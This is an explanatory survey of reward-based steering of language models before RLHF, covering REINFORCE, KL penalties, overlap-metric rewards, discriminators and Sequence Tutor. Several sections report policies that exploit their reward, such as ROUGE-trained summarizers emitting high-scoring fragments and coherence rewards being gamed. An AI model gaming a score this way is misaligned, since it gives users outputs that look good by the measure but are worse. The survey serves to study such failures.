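# Steering language models with learned rewards before RLHF, and what later training kept

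## What it means to steer a language model with a reward

Steering a language model with a reward means changing what the model writes so that its texts score higher on a numerical measure. The measure might be a formula that counts the words a translation shares with a human one, a network that recognises positive sentiment, or a prediction of which of two summaries a person would prefer. Researchers tried all of these between about 2015 and 2022, mostly on narrow tasks such as translating, summarising and continuing stories, with models far smaller than those of 2026. The best-known result of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one of several components of the training that follows a model's first pass over web text.

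### Next-token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

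$$P_\theta(y)=P_\theta(y_1)\cdot P_\theta(y_2\mid y_1)\cdot P_\theta(y_3\mid y_1 y_2)\cdots P_\theta(y_k\mid y_1\cdots y_{k-1})$$

Here y is a text of k tokens, and θ denotes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, computes the next distribution and repeats. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling.

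Likelihood training adjusts the weights so that human-written text becomes more probable. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the sum of these losses. Developers use this loss in pretraining, on a very large body of general text, and often again in supervised fine-tuning, on examples of the task they care about.

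Temperature changes the distribution at sampling time. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by the temperature T before the conversion makes the distribution sharper if T is below 1 and flatter if T is above 1. For example, if only two tokens can follow "The film was", "fine" with probability 0.8 and "superb" with probability 0.2, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "fine" approaches 1. Temperature is a crude kind of steering because it can exaggerate or soften the existing ranking but can't make "superb" more likely than "fine".

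### Why likelihood does not express "good"

Yang's *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course on language processing, illustrates the problem with the training text "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Predicting "adventure" instead of "fantasy" is slightly wrong, while predicting "musical" is badly wrong. But the loss at that position depends only on the probability of "fantasy", so two models that give that word the same probability receive the same penalty, whichever wrong word they favor. Open-ended requests, such as one for a story about a dog and a grasshopper, have no right answer to compare against.

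Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made the same complaint about whole summaries: the likelihood objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym. They added that the model learns to imitate even the bad human examples. Their examples were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Paid labelers rated these for overall quality on a seven-point scale and gave 23% of them the top mark. A model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to imitate such summaries, got the top mark 20% of the time, so it came close to matching the human examples but still fell short of the top mark on most summaries.

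Likelihood training also differs from generation in that the model always continues human text during training but continues its own text when generating. An early mistake can therefore lead it into contexts unlike anything in the training data. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text by keeping several partial texts and extending the likeliest, can improve quality a good deal, but it can also produce repetition.

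Likelihood training is still necessary. It gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge, and the reward methods described here start from a model that already has both.

### Policy, reward and REINFORCE

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the word to a language model, and later work kept the usage. The model's actions are tokens, and training changes the probabilities it gives them. The reward is a number given to a finished text. The reference model is a frozen copy of the pretrained or supervised model from which the policy starts, kept for comparison. Training aims to raise the average reward of the texts the policy generates.

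Steering a language model with a reward is an unusual form of reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that the usual learner starts from random behaviour and often gets a reward at each step, while a language model starts out fluent and typically gets one reward for an entire response.

The technical obstacle is that likelihood training relies on calculus to work out how each weight affects the loss, and a reward often allows no such calculation. A count of matching words does not vary smoothly with the weights, and neither does a person's opinion. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way round this called REINFORCE. For a prompt x and a sampled text y, the change in the weights is

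$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward for y, b is a number called the baseline, and α is a small positive step size. The last factor is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the log-probability of y. Each training step samples a text, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score minus the baseline, or lowers it if the score is below the baseline.

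The rule works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This identity turns the gradient of the average reward into an average over texts that the policy generates, which a batch of samples can estimate. Williams proved that, with one step size for all weights, the expected update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. The proof needs no derivative of the reward. Williams also covered the case that matters for text, where a single reward arrives at the end of an episode of many steps. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier, whether or not it affected the score.

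Yang's lecture shows what the baseline does using two scored summaries of a news report about an earthquake in San Francisco. One mentions the earthquake, the minor damage and the absence of injuries, and scores 8.0. The other describes the Bay Area's good weather and its risk of earthquakes and wildfires, and scores 1.2. With a baseline of zero, the update pushes up the probability of both summaries, the good one more strongly. If the baseline is instead the average score of earlier summaries, say 4.6, the multipliers become +3.4 and −3.4, and the update pushes the weak summary's probability down.

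A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled text. Probabilities must sum to one, so a constant push on every text, weighted by how often the policy produces it, cancels out. A well-chosen baseline reduces noise, which is considerable because each update rests on a small number of random texts. Yang lists unstable training and wasteful use of samples among the problems of the plain method. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used a later, related method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

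REINFORCE requires only that the reward be a number, so the same update rule could be used with overlap counts, classifiers and human ratings. It also means that a score of 8.0 produces the same update whether it reflects a good summary or a fault in the scorer.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what training does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is the average of the negative log-probability:

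$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model ρ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit of both is the nat. The two-token example from above gives these values, if the original model serves as the reference:

| Distribution | "fine" | "superb" | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
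|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sharpened policy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Reversed policy | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 1.30 |

A temperature of 0.5 would produce the sharpened policy, and a reward for enthusiasm might produce the reversed one. Both put nearly all their probability on one next word and have the same entropy, but the reversed policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about sixteen times as large. A loss of variety is therefore different from a departure from ordinary language, and a researcher who tracks only one can miss the other.

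KL divergence is not symmetric. Measured from the reference model's side, the reversed policy is 1.76 nats away. The form written above averages over the policy's texts, so the divergence is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model almost never would. Over a longer text, the divergences of the individual tokens add up. Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats in one set of runs with 24-token continuations, or about a third of a nat per token. Many experiments subtract a multiple of this divergence, called the KL penalty, from the reward.

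### Three separate choices

The reward can come from a fixed formula, such as an overlap metric, or from a trained network, which makes it a learned reward. The network may be trained on labelled examples of an attribute (a classifier reward) or on human judgements of which text is better (a reward model).

Methods also differ in where the reward acts. Training changes the weights, so the policy then writes differently without further help. Decoding-time control leaves the weights frozen and alters token choices or internal activations during generation. Best-of-n is simpler still: it draws n texts from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

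Steering also requires a way to keep the output close to ordinary language, because a high score does not guarantee readable text. One way is the KL penalty. Another is to continue some likelihood training alongside training on the reward.

These choices are largely independent. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained one policy on a sentiment classifier's score and another on a reward model fitted to people's preferences, and used PPO with a KL constraint for both. Considering the choices separately helps diagnose failures. When a steered model produces gibberish, the cause may be the scorer, the strength of the optimisation or a missing constraint, and each needs a different fix.

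### What "pre-RLHF" means

People apply the label "pre-RLHF" in hindsight, and it is literally wrong for the last years of the period, when researchers were already doing RLHF without calling it that. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues sampled texts from a language model, asked people to pick the best of four, fitted a reward model to the choices, and optimised the policy against that reward model with a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues followed the same steps in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of their labelers. Lambert writes that the method was also called "reinforcement learning from human preferences" in its early days, and credits the 2019 paper with establishing much of the vocabulary. Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 team, looks back in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) on "working on RLHF in 2017-2020".

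In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to a wide range of instructions, whereas earlier work had handled one task at a time. Lambert treats its three stages (supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, reinforcement learning) as the canonical recipe. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. So "pre-RLHF" is best read as "before RLHF became standard in 2022".

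Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper also co-wrote the 2020 one, and Long Ouyang, second author in 2020, was first author of the InstructGPT paper. This overlap is some evidence against any claim that the field forgot its early lessons.

The main dates, most of the early ones from the survey of prior work in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, are these:

- **1992:** Williams publishes REINFORCE.
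- **2015:** Ranzato and colleagues train text generators on BLEU and ROUGE, which score overlap with human reference texts.
- **2016:** Wu and colleagues apply a BLEU reward to machine translation.
- **2017:** Jaques and colleagues use rewards from music theory and a KL constraint to keep a generator near its pretrained version.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues train agents in Atari games from human comparisons of short clips.
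- **2018:** Kreutzer and colleagues use human evaluations of translations as rewards.
- **2019:** Jaques and colleagues train dialogue models on implicit signs of human preference.
- **September 2019:** Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2 on human comparisons; Böhm and colleagues do similar work on summaries at about the same time.
- **December 2019:** Dathathri and colleagues steer a frozen GPT-2 by altering its activations during generation.
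- **September 2020:** Stiennon and colleagues train summarisers that labelers prefer to the human-written references.
- **2022:** Ouyang and colleagues publish InstructGPT.

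## Rewards from overlap metrics, classifiers and discriminators

Many early experiments used rewards that a computer could calculate without anyone reading the policy's text. These rewards came from fixed formulas, frozen classifiers or discriminators. A fixed formula, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words that the text shares with a human reference. Researchers train a frozen classifier beforehand to recognise an attribute, such as coherence, and leave it unchanged while the policy trains. They train a discriminator to tell the policy's texts from human ones, and keep retraining it as the policy changes. All three rely on existing human writing or labels.

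Most of the policies here were recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal state from word to word. General-purpose language models have since replaced them, so the recurrent networks' scores are now useful mainly for comparing training methods within the same experiment.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Both metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, a metric for translation, is built on precision: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

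$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Without it, a policy could score well by producing only a few words likely to appear in the reference.

ROUGE, a metric for summaries, is based on recall. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure the share of the reference's single words and word pairs, respectively, that occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines recall and precision.

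These counts can score a false output above a fair paraphrase. For example, the made-up reference headline "police arrest two men after the robbery" has six word pairs. The output "two men detained over theft" is a fair paraphrase but shares only one pair, so its ROUGE-2 recall is 0.17. The output "police arrest two men before the robbery" is false but shares four pairs, so it scores 0.67.

### Exposure bias and MIXER

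In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues gave two reasons for training directly on overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. First, researchers used these metrics to judge whole texts but trained models to predict one word at a time. Second, models continued human text during training but their own text during generation, a mismatch that Ranzato and colleagues called exposure bias.

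An existing remedy, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes fed the model its own previous word during training but kept the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that this could train the model to repeat words. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

REINFORCE has no such problem, because it scores whatever text the model writes. But it needs some samples that score better than others, and a randomly initialised policy choosing among some 10,000 words almost never writes a sentence that earns anything. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a likelihood-trained model and handed over to REINFORCE gradually. Their schedule, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), works as follows:

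1. Train with the likelihood loss on complete human texts for a set number of passes through the data.
2. For a text of T words, keep the likelihood loss on the first T − Δ words. Let the model write the last Δ words, typically two or three, then score the text and apply REINFORCE to those words.
3. After more passes, let the model write the last 2Δ words, then 3Δ, until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

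With 15-word headlines and Δ = 3, the handover takes five stages. The baseline was a linear regression that predicted the final reward from the network's internal state at each word.

| Task and metric | Likelihood | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

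MIXER scored best on every task, but the reward doesn't seem to account for all of the gain. In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of the improvement without a BLEU reward, which suggests that most of the gain came from the model practicing on its own output. In headline writing, the same method did worse than plain likelihood training, so the ROUGE reward probably mattered more there.

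The gradual schedule was essential in these experiments. REINFORCE from a random start did not converge in a reasonable time, and combining the two losses without the schedule also failed.

Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline models on the metric they had not trained on. The likelihood-trained model had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. They took this as a reason to train a model on the metric that will be used to test it. The result is also an early sign that a policy can improve on one overlap metric while getting worse on another.

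### The model's own best guess as a baseline

MIXER's learned baseline was an extra component that could itself be wrong. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, removed it. For each image, their program produces one caption by sampling and another greedily, by taking the most probable word at every step. It scores both, and the greedy caption's score serves as the baseline:

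$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(r(y)-r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here y is the sampled caption and ŷ the greedy one. Since ŷ does not depend on y, its score is a valid baseline. Training makes a sample more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is what the model would produce in use. This baseline rises as the model improves. The method needs one extra generation per image and no second network.

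The main reward was CIDEr, an overlap metric for captions. On the same basic model, CIDEr scores were 90.9 with likelihood training, 101.9 with MIXER without a baseline, 104.9 with MIXER and its learned baseline, and 106.3 with self-critical training. Most of the gain came from training on CIDEr, and the better baseline added less. Rennie and colleagues also found that captioning did not need MIXER's staged switch to reward training, as long as the model had likelihood training first. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) changed the baseline again to further reduce noise in the updates.

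Rennie and colleagues then trained the same model on each of four metrics in turn. METEOR, the fourth, is an overlap metric that can also match related word forms. The table shows how many points each score rose or fell compared with likelihood training.

| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | **+15.4** | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
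| BLEU | +3.5 | **+4.6** | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | **+3.1** | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | **+1.8** |

Each metric rose most when it was the reward. Training on CIDEr raised all four, so the team adopted it. Training on METEOR lowered the other three below their levels after likelihood training. But all four metrics are automatic comparisons with human captions, so even gains on all of them are only weak evidence that people would prefer the resulting captions.

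### Higher BLEU and unchanged human ratings at Google

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Yonghui Wu and colleagues, tested that question with human raters. BLEU suits a whole test set better than a single sentence, which can score zero for lack of a four-word match. The team therefore used a variant called GLEU, which is the smaller of the precision and the recall over all runs of one to four words. The baseline was the average reward of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence. The team first trained each model to convergence with likelihood, then kept a small likelihood term in the objective during the reward phase.

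On English to French, reward training raised the average BLEU score of single models from 38.95 to 39.92. On English to German, the score barely changed, going from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. The team then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

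| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, then reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU scores and human ratings were both much higher for the neural system than for the phrase-based one. They differed only on the last 0.81 BLEU points, which came from optimising a close relative of BLEU directly. This is consistent with a metric that ranks independently built systems well but becomes less informative once it is the training target. The result does not prove this, since the team listed two other possible explanations, the small sample and a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice. The 0.02 drop in the rating is also not evidence of harm.

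Part of the BLEU gain was also possible without reward training. Two adjustments to the translation search, one correcting for length and one penalising untranslated source words, raised the likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU on the development set. They added only about 0.2 points after reward training, apparently because the model had already learned to cover the whole source sentence. Reward training took about three days, on top of six for the basic French model. The team left it out of the experiments on Google's production data, writing that the results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality".

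### Summaries that scored high and read badly

The Google result left open whether optimising an overlap metric could do actual damage. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, showed that it could. Their model wrote summaries of several sentences for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared likelihood training, self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and a mixture of the two losses:

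$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{likelihood}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

The value of γ makes the likelihood term look negligible, but the two losses are on different scales and γ mostly corrects for that.

For the human test, they picked 100 articles at random. Five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

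| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The policy trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. It was also the least relevant, although relevance is closer to what ROUGE is supposed to measure. The mixed objective scored somewhat lower on ROUGE-L but got the highest human ratings for both readability and relevance. With this sample, its 0.28-point lead over likelihood training in readability could be partly noise, but noise can't easily explain why the reward-only policy scored more than two and a half points below both.

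In one printed example, about a Formula 1 race that Jenson Button failed to start, the reward-only summary begins well and then breaks into fragments: "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. Paulus and colleagues found that such short, truncated sentences near the end were the reward-only model's most common readability problem. ROUGE counts matching words and doesn't measure grammar, so a policy loses little reward by adding fragments that might match. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

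The likelihood term helps because it penalises the policy whenever human word sequences become improbable under it, but it does not ensure that the text is true. The mixed summary of the same article is mostly grammatical but wrongly calls Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". Its ROUGE score was still higher than the likelihood-trained model's.

Restricting what the policy can do also helps. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) also trained on ROUGE in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, but their system selects whole sentences from the article, so it can't produce fragments like those above, though it can still select poor sentences. They reported that its summaries were fluent and informative.

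### Classifiers of coherence and entailment

Summaries made of selected sentences have their own weakness: each sentence is grammatical, but they may not fit together. Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a learned reward for this. They trained a network to give a pair of adjacent sentences from a news article a higher score than a pair whose second sentence came from elsewhere nearby in the same article. On test pairs it preferred the true neighbour 71.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then froze it and used this reward:

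$$r=\mathrm{ROUGE}+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Coherence}$$

The results depended on λ. At 1.0 and 0.1, ROUGE fell quickly and the policy learned to select uninformative consecutive sentences. This was to be expected, because the coherence network had been trained with consecutive sentences as its examples of coherence. At 0.005, the coherence reward dropped to about zero. At 0.01, both parts of the reward rose.

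With λ at 0.01, the extra reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.25 to 40.95, a difference within the margin of error. Three volunteers ranked the two systems' summaries of 50 articles, giving 1 to the better and 2 to the worse, or 1 to both in a tie. The average rank for coherence improved from 1.325 to 1.092, and the overall rank from 1.492 to 1.209. Wu and Hu were surprised that informativeness also improved, from 1.183 to 1.125, and suggested that ROUGE might not be a gold standard even as a measure of it. So a scorer that was wrong on more than a quarter of its test pairs still improved the summaries when its weight was small and another reward discouraged exploiting its obvious loophole.

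Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used two learned scorers to train a model that writes summaries in its own words. One was an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one sentence follows logically from another. The reward was the average probability that the reference summary entails each sentence of the generated one. They used the reference summary because the whole article worked less well. They thought this was probably because the classifier had not been trained on such long inputs.

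The other scorer estimated which words are important. Pasunuru and Bansal trained it on a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked the answers to questions, and used its estimates to weight the words in ROUGE.

They foresaw that a very short sentence could score well on the entailment reward, because it makes few claims and so is easy to entail. They therefore multiplied the reward by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. As written, the formula has no upper limit, so it replaces the incentive to write short summaries with some incentive to write long ones.

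They alternated the two rewards between training batches instead of choosing a weight such as λ, and they kept a likelihood term throughout. ROUGE-1 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 39.41 after likelihood training, 39.99 with a plain ROUGE reward and 40.43 with both learned scorers. The difference was larger on a separate collection of news articles that the models had not trained on, where the scores were 35.50, 35.97 and 38.95 in the same order. This second result is better evidence that the policy learned something general from the scorers.

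In a human evaluation on 100 samples, judges preferred the new system to an earlier published one for relevance by 55 to 34 and for readability by 54 to 33, with the rest undecided. But Pasunuru and Bansal did not ask people to compare it with their own ROUGE-only policy, so the result doesn't show that the learned scorers caused the preference. The average entailment score rose from 27.21% to 28.98%, but this is limited evidence because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

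### Discriminators and the moving target

A frozen classifier measures one attribute that a researcher has thought of in advance. For an open-ended task such as poetry, it's hard to list the attributes that matter. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid the list by training two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives the objective, here with π as the policy and p as the distribution of human text:

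$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))]$$

With images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the image look more real. This doesn't work for text, because there may be no word in the vocabulary a small step away from the current one. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) solved this by treating the discriminator's estimate as an ordinary reward and applying REINFORCE.

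They also gave each word its own reward. After each word, the policy finishes the text several times, and the word's reward is the discriminator's average score for the finished versions. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) shows why this helps with an example in which a person answers "what's your name" with "I am John" and the model answers "I don't know". A single reward for the whole reply would discourage "I" as much as "don't know". However, with five completions per word, a 20-word reply requires generating 100 extra texts.

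Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. Instead of using human text, they trained on 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens generated by a network with random weights. They then measured how improbable each trained model's output was under that network, so lower scores are better. The scores were 9.038 for likelihood training, 8.946 for a policy rewarded with BLEU and 8.736 for SeqGAN.

The SeqGAN paper also trained models on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains. Seventy experts judged whether each of 60 poems, 20 from each source, was written by a human. They judged poems from likelihood training to be human 42% of the time, compared with 54% for SeqGAN and 60% for real poets. Twenty poems per source is a small sample, but the judges were qualified and nobody had trained a model on their opinions.

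A weakness of the artificial test is that a model can do well on it by repeating a few very probable sequences. Later work found that a likelihood-trained model, sampled at a lower temperature, could match text GANs on quality and variety together.

The training itself was delicate. For a given policy π, the best possible discriminator gives a text y the score

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}$$

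Suppose a short reply has probability 0.01 in human text. When the policy produces it with probability 0.0025, its score is 0.8. If training raises the policy's probability to 0.04, the score falls to 0.2. The reward therefore depends on how often the policy already writes a text as well as on the text itself, so training the policy to produce high-scoring texts more often lowers their scores. If the policy matched the distribution of human text exactly, every score would be one half and the reward would carry no information.

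Discriminators are not optimal in practice, and they can fail by being too weak or too strong. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times between discriminator updates, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Learning became stable when they retrained the discriminator after every round of generator training.

Li and colleagues met the opposite problem in dialogue. Although they started from a likelihood-trained model, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts human text, shot up after a few hours of training. They explained that the generator occasionally gets worse by accident, and the discriminator then recognises nearly all of its replies. Every reply scores close to zero, so the scores give no direction for improvement. To remedy this, they alternated updates on the reward with ordinary likelihood updates on human replies. Google, and Paulus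 and colleagues, used the same safeguard when their rewards were fixed formulas.

With the safeguard in place, three judges preferred the adversarial model's reply in 62% of 200 single-reply comparisons and a strong earlier system's reply in 18%. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The same approach did not clearly improve machine translation. Li and colleagues suspected that it helps most where many different replies are acceptable.

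Their other measurements show that fooling a discriminator doesn't always mean a reply is good. They trained a separate network to recognise machine-written replies. Replies randomly sampled from the likelihood-trained model fooled it 37.2% of the time, while those from the best adversarial model fooled it only 9.8% of the time. But many of the sampled replies were incoherent or irrelevant. In a second test, a network could tell the sampled replies from randomly chosen human ones with only 67.9% accuracy, against 95.2% for the adversarial model's replies. The sampled replies had passed as human partly because they had so little to do with the conversation.

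Retraining has one advantage over freezing. If a policy finds a phrase that a frozen classifier wrongly scores highly, it can repeat that phrase throughout training. A discriminator is soon retrained with the phrase among its machine-written examples and learns to reject it. But it learns to recognise resemblance to the training corpus, so nothing in its training teaches it to score good human text above bad.

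### Are star ratings human preferences?

The boundary between a classifier reward and a model of human preference can be unclear. For example, a researcher might train a network to predict reviewers' star ratings from the text of their film reviews, then use its predictions as a reward. Every label in the training data came from a person expressing a like or dislike.

However, the stars record what the reviewer thought of the film, and nobody has judged the review itself. An accurate sentiment classifier should score "Superb, superb, I adored every minute" higher than a careful three-star review that explains who might enjoy the film and who would be bored, but someone deciding whether to buy a ticket would probably find the three-star review more useful. The network is therefore a classifier reward, even though its labels are human evaluations.

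A network counts as a reward model if it is fitted to people's judgments of how good a text is, whether they rated single texts or compared two. A network fitted to readers' star ratings of how useful the reviews themselves were would qualify. Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment classifier does not, because the people who labeled its training data judged whether one sentence follows from another, not whether a summary was good.

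If the task is simply to write more positive text, and raters would choose the more positive of two texts, then a classifier trained on star ratings is a reasonable stand-in for their choices. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method using a sentiment classifier as a known target.

The distinction matters in practice because a bad result needs a different fix in each case, even though REINFORCE uses both scores in the same way and a reward model can also pick up accidental features of the texts that people happened to prefer. When a policy rewarded by a classifier of star ratings writes "superb, superb, superb", the classifier may be right that the text is positive. More star ratings would not help, so the researcher has to choose a different target. When a reward model gives a high score to a text that people dislike, it has mispredicted their preferences, and asking people about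 similar texts can correct the error.

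## The penalty for moving away from the original model

Google, Paulus and colleagues, and Li and colleagues kept their policies readable by continuing likelihood training on human text. The KL penalty needs no human text during the reward phase. With ρ as the frozen reference model and π as the policy, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

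The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 2, moving one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 2.

### KL control and Sequence Tutor

The objective comes from KL control, a branch of stochastic control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for deviating from some default behaviour. Todorov (2007), Kappen and colleagues (2012) and Rawlik and colleagues (2012) developed it for general control problems. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first posted in 2016) applied it to a trained sequence generator. The default behaviour was that of the generator, frozen after likelihood training.

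Jaques and colleagues used the penalty because hand-crafted rewards, they wrote, often "cannot be fully trusted". They wrote that data alone was not enough either, since a network trained on melodies wandered without a theme and repeated notes. MIXER and similar methods used likelihood training only as a starting point, which reward training then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues wanted the reward to correct particular faults while the policy kept most of what it had learned from data.

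They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then wrote a reward based on a textbook of composition. The reward was higher for melodies that stay in key, start on the key note, resolve large leaps and develop a short motif. Each excessive repetition of a note subtracted 100 points, while having a single highest or lowest note added only 3.

The KL penalty has two parts, which explains the three variants they compared:

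$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\rho(y)]+H(\pi)$$

One part of the penalty rewards the policy for writing notes the reference model finds probable, and the other rewards entropy. All three variants train a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible next note. The Q variant uses only the log-probability part, so its optimal policy always picks the same note in a given context, and the team had to add randomness when generating. The Ψ variant uses both parts, and its policy chooses each note with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). The G variant has the same objective as Ψ but learns only a correction to the frozen reference model, so its policy is proportional to ρ · exp(G), where ρ is the probability the reference model gives the note.

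The team generated 100,000 melodies from each model:

| Measure | Likelihood only | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in over-repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies starting on the key note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

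A policy trained only on the music rules drifted so far that the frozen network gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what it would have given notes picked at random from the 38 options. All three variants stayed closer to the frozen network. G stayed closest, yet more than a quarter of its notes were out of key, which almost never happened with the frozen network. A small average distance from the reference model therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps any particular good behavior.

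In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies of all three variants to those of the original network, and preferred Q and Ψ to G. The test did not include the policy trained on the rules alone, so it shows that the rules improved the music but not whether the penalty helped.

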